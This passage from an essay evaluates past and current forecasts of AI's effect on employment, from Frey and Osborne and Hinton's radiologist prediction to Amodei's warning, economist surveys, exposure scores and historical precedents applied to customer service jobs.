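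The United States added about 20 million jobs in the next ten years. This refutes the 47 percent figure as a forecast of job losses, but it does not refute the paper. The figure also depended on the method. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers reported instead of treating each occupation as a unit, and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

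We can check some of Frey and Osborne's judgments about what machines could do. They treated originality as a barrier to automation, and their model gave software developers and writers only about a 4 percent chance of being automatable. Both occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. Someone who used their list to choose a safe career could have chosen badly, even though total employment grew.

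### Hinton's radiologists

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, counts this forecast as a miss, along with three of the four others whose deadlines had passed. It grades only the most prominent predictions, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

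Hinton was partly right about capability. In 2020 a Google system did at least as well as radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But radiologists also read many other kinds of scan, carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr he had been thinking only of image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

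An American radiologist trains for about nine years after college. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Geoffrey Hinton advised, they would have been short of new ones well into the 2020s, when demand was rising. A forecast that is right about the direction of change but ten years early can still seriously harm people who choose a career based on it.

### Amodei's warning

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but he also has unusually good information about it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) repeated the five-year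 period in November 2026. The deadline should stay at May 2030, because the forecast could never fail if the five years restarted with each retelling.

In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Amodei's emphasis has also changed. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a general substitute for human labor. In May he said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people could do much more of the remaining 10 percent. In June he again suggested that lasting job losses might be intrinsic to the technology.

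The 2025 warning contains two separate forecasts, one about entry-level office and professional jobs and one about unemployment. Suppose 40 percent of workers have office or professional jobs and a quarter of those jobs are entry-level. Half of the entry-level jobs would then be 5 percent of all employment. If everyone who lost one stayed unemployed and nobody else was affected, unemployment would rise from 4.2 to about 9 percent. If most of them took worse jobs instead, the forecast about entry-level jobs could come true while unemployment barely changed.

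Neither part of the forecast is close to coming true yet. Ten percent unemployment would mean about 10 million more people out of work, or roughly 210,000 more every month from June 2026 to May 2030. Payroll records showed that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11 percent, far less than half.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, but Kaymak's study found a larger rise in unemployment in occupations exposed to AI. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year, a forecast that can be checked in July 2027. The headline on Lichtenberg's article is premature, because a forecast that runs to 2030 cannot be settled by a lack of job losses in 2026.

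### Too little progress expected, and few job losses

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
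| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most. AI researchers also underestimated its progress in mathematics. In December 2024 the median researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

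The forecasts were most wrong about capability, less wrong about adoption, and right about employment. But predicting no large change in employment over 18 months takes little skill, because employment seldom changes much in that time without a recession. The record shows that capability can progress fast without causing quick job losses, but the same forecasters may not recognize when losses begin.

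For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists' median forecast for US unemployment in 2030 was 5 percent. When asked to assume "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms all customer service agents and paralegals, they raised their forecast only to 6 percent, far below Amodei's range.

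Unemployment figures leave out people who stop looking for work, so the survey also asked about labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The share was 62.6 percent in January 2025. For 2030, the economists expected 61.5 percent with slow AI progress and 59.3 percent with rapid progress, a difference of about 6 million people. By 2050, they expected 55 percent with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

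The economists may have repeated the error Todd found. They gave a 39 percent chance to a "slow" scenario in which AI in 2030 can do only half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, yet some agents already finish software tasks that take a person a week. Correcting this would not change their unemployment forecast much, since they expected even rapid progress to add only one percentage point. In the long run, the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

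Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *The AI expectations gap*. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and by a similar amount. Both studies can be right, because groups can have the same average view of AI's effects even when individuals within each group disagree widely.

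Economists are publicly voicing more worry about AI. ABC7 San Francisco's *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that hundreds of them signed an open letter warning that AI could put many people out of work. The letter's prediction that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" gives a time frame but no measurable quantity, so nobody will be able to score its accuracy.

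### Where the errors came from

Among the older forecasts, only *The Triple Revolution* clearly failed because it overestimated what the machines could do. Keynes misjudged how people would use their gains. Hinton expected the capability too soon, but his larger error was to treat reading images as a radiologist's whole job and to ignore growing demand for scans. Seven famous forecasts are a poor sample, though, since alarming predictions are more likely to become famous.

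Less famous forecasts of job losses have sometimes been good. In 1917, AT&T's engineers forecast how many operators automatic switching would replace, and the results in smaller cities that changed over suggest they were fairly close. They were forecasting one task at a company that controlled its own adoption of the technology, so they had far fewer steps to get wrong than someone forecasting national unemployment.

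### Exposure scores

The most widely used exposure scores come from a 2023 paper led by researchers at OpenAI. A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By this measure, 19 percent of American workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls such scores "signals, not forecasts" because they describe what one model could do at one date and leave out adoption and demand. Bookkeepers and stock clerks would have had similar scores in 1980, but their pay later moved in opposite directions.

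The scores are also unstable. Lund and colleagues describe a study in which three newer models rated exposure using the same instructions, and their average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Another study found that different researchers' scores were only weakly correlated, and that some correlations were negative. Combining five sets of scores explained about 30 percent of the differences in unemployment risk between occupations, much more than any single set did.

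### Economic models

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes a path for AI and then calculates how many workers it displaces and how long they search for new jobs, which exposure scores leave out. In the scenario with modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

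The calculation makes each assumption visible, but the result depends mostly on the path for AI that the forecaster assumes. The extreme case assumes that AI is already doing the work. The rapid scenario in the survey of economists assumed only that AI could do it, which may be one reason the economists expected so much less unemployment.

### Base rates from history

Forecasters can also look at what usually happened in similar cases. Total employment recovered after every earlier wave of machinery, which suggests a low chance of permanent mass unemployment. Schneider and Vipond object that writers on automation seldom look beyond a simplified account of the British industrial revolution, which makes the effects of past automation seem less harmful than they were. Total employment figures also don't show that some hand spinners never found other work.

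They also argue that a precedent must match the new technology in scale. An economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern statistics could not have predicted the next hundred years, and data from the last fifty years may mislead us in the same way. This is a good warning against relying only on recent cases. But nobody knows yet how large AI's effect will be, so a forecaster who chooses the industrial revolution for its scale is assuming much of what the forecast is supposed to determine.

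### One occupation, three precedents

American companies employ about 2.75 million customer service representatives. Three cases from earlier sections imply very different forecasts for how many there will be in ten years.

New York printing offices cut about a third of their printers after installing linotypes, but by most accounts newspapers with the machines employed as many printers as before by about 1900. If companies that adopt AI agents followed this pattern, they would cut about a third of their support staff and then hire again, leaving roughly 2.75 million jobs.

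The bottle trade went from about 10,000 skilled workers and apprentices in 1905 to fewer than 3,000 workers in 1924. At the same average rate of decline, the number of support jobs after ten years would be

2.75 × 0.3^(10/19) ≈ 1.46 million.

The number of telephone operators grew by 35 percent in the 1920s, when AT&T converted the first third of its telephones to automatic switching, and fell by 16 percent in the 1930s, as the converted share approached 60 percent. Customer support would have 3.7 million workers in ten years if its employment grew as operators' did in the 1920s, and 2.3 million if it fell as theirs did in the 1930s.

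| Precedent | Support jobs after ten years | What would have to be true |
|---|---:|---|
| Linotype | 2.75 million | Trained staff run the agents, and demand for support grows as fast as each person's output |
| Automatic bottle machine | 1.46 million | Agents handle nearly every kind of problem, and demand grows much more slowly than output per worker |
| Telephone switching, 1920s | 3.7 million | Companies convert slowly while demand grows quickly |
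| Telephone switching, 1930s | 2.3 million | Conversion outpaces demand, and people keep the harder calls |

The linotype forecast requires an implausible growth in demand. If each worker with agents handled four times as many problems, customers would need to bring four times as many to keep employment level. Most people contact a company only when something goes wrong, though they might ask for more help if they never had to wait. Demand for support is more like demand for bottles, whose cost was a small part of what the final buyer paid. The telephone forecasts may be too slow, because a company can start using an agent without rewiring buildings or replacing its customers' telephones. None of the three cases accounts for work moving to the Philippines, which could reduce the American total even if AI agents had little effect.

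Employment figures cannot yet choose between these precedents. The number of American representatives has fallen slightly since 2023, while bottle blowers and telephone operators were both still increasing shortly before their numbers fell. Two other measures would be more useful: the share of problems that agents solve without a person, and the total number of problems customers bring. If agents solve 80 percent and the rest take people 50 percent longer than the old average, the work left for people is

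0.2 × 1.5 = 30 percent

of what it was. Customers would then have to bring about 3.3 times as many problems to keep everyone employed.
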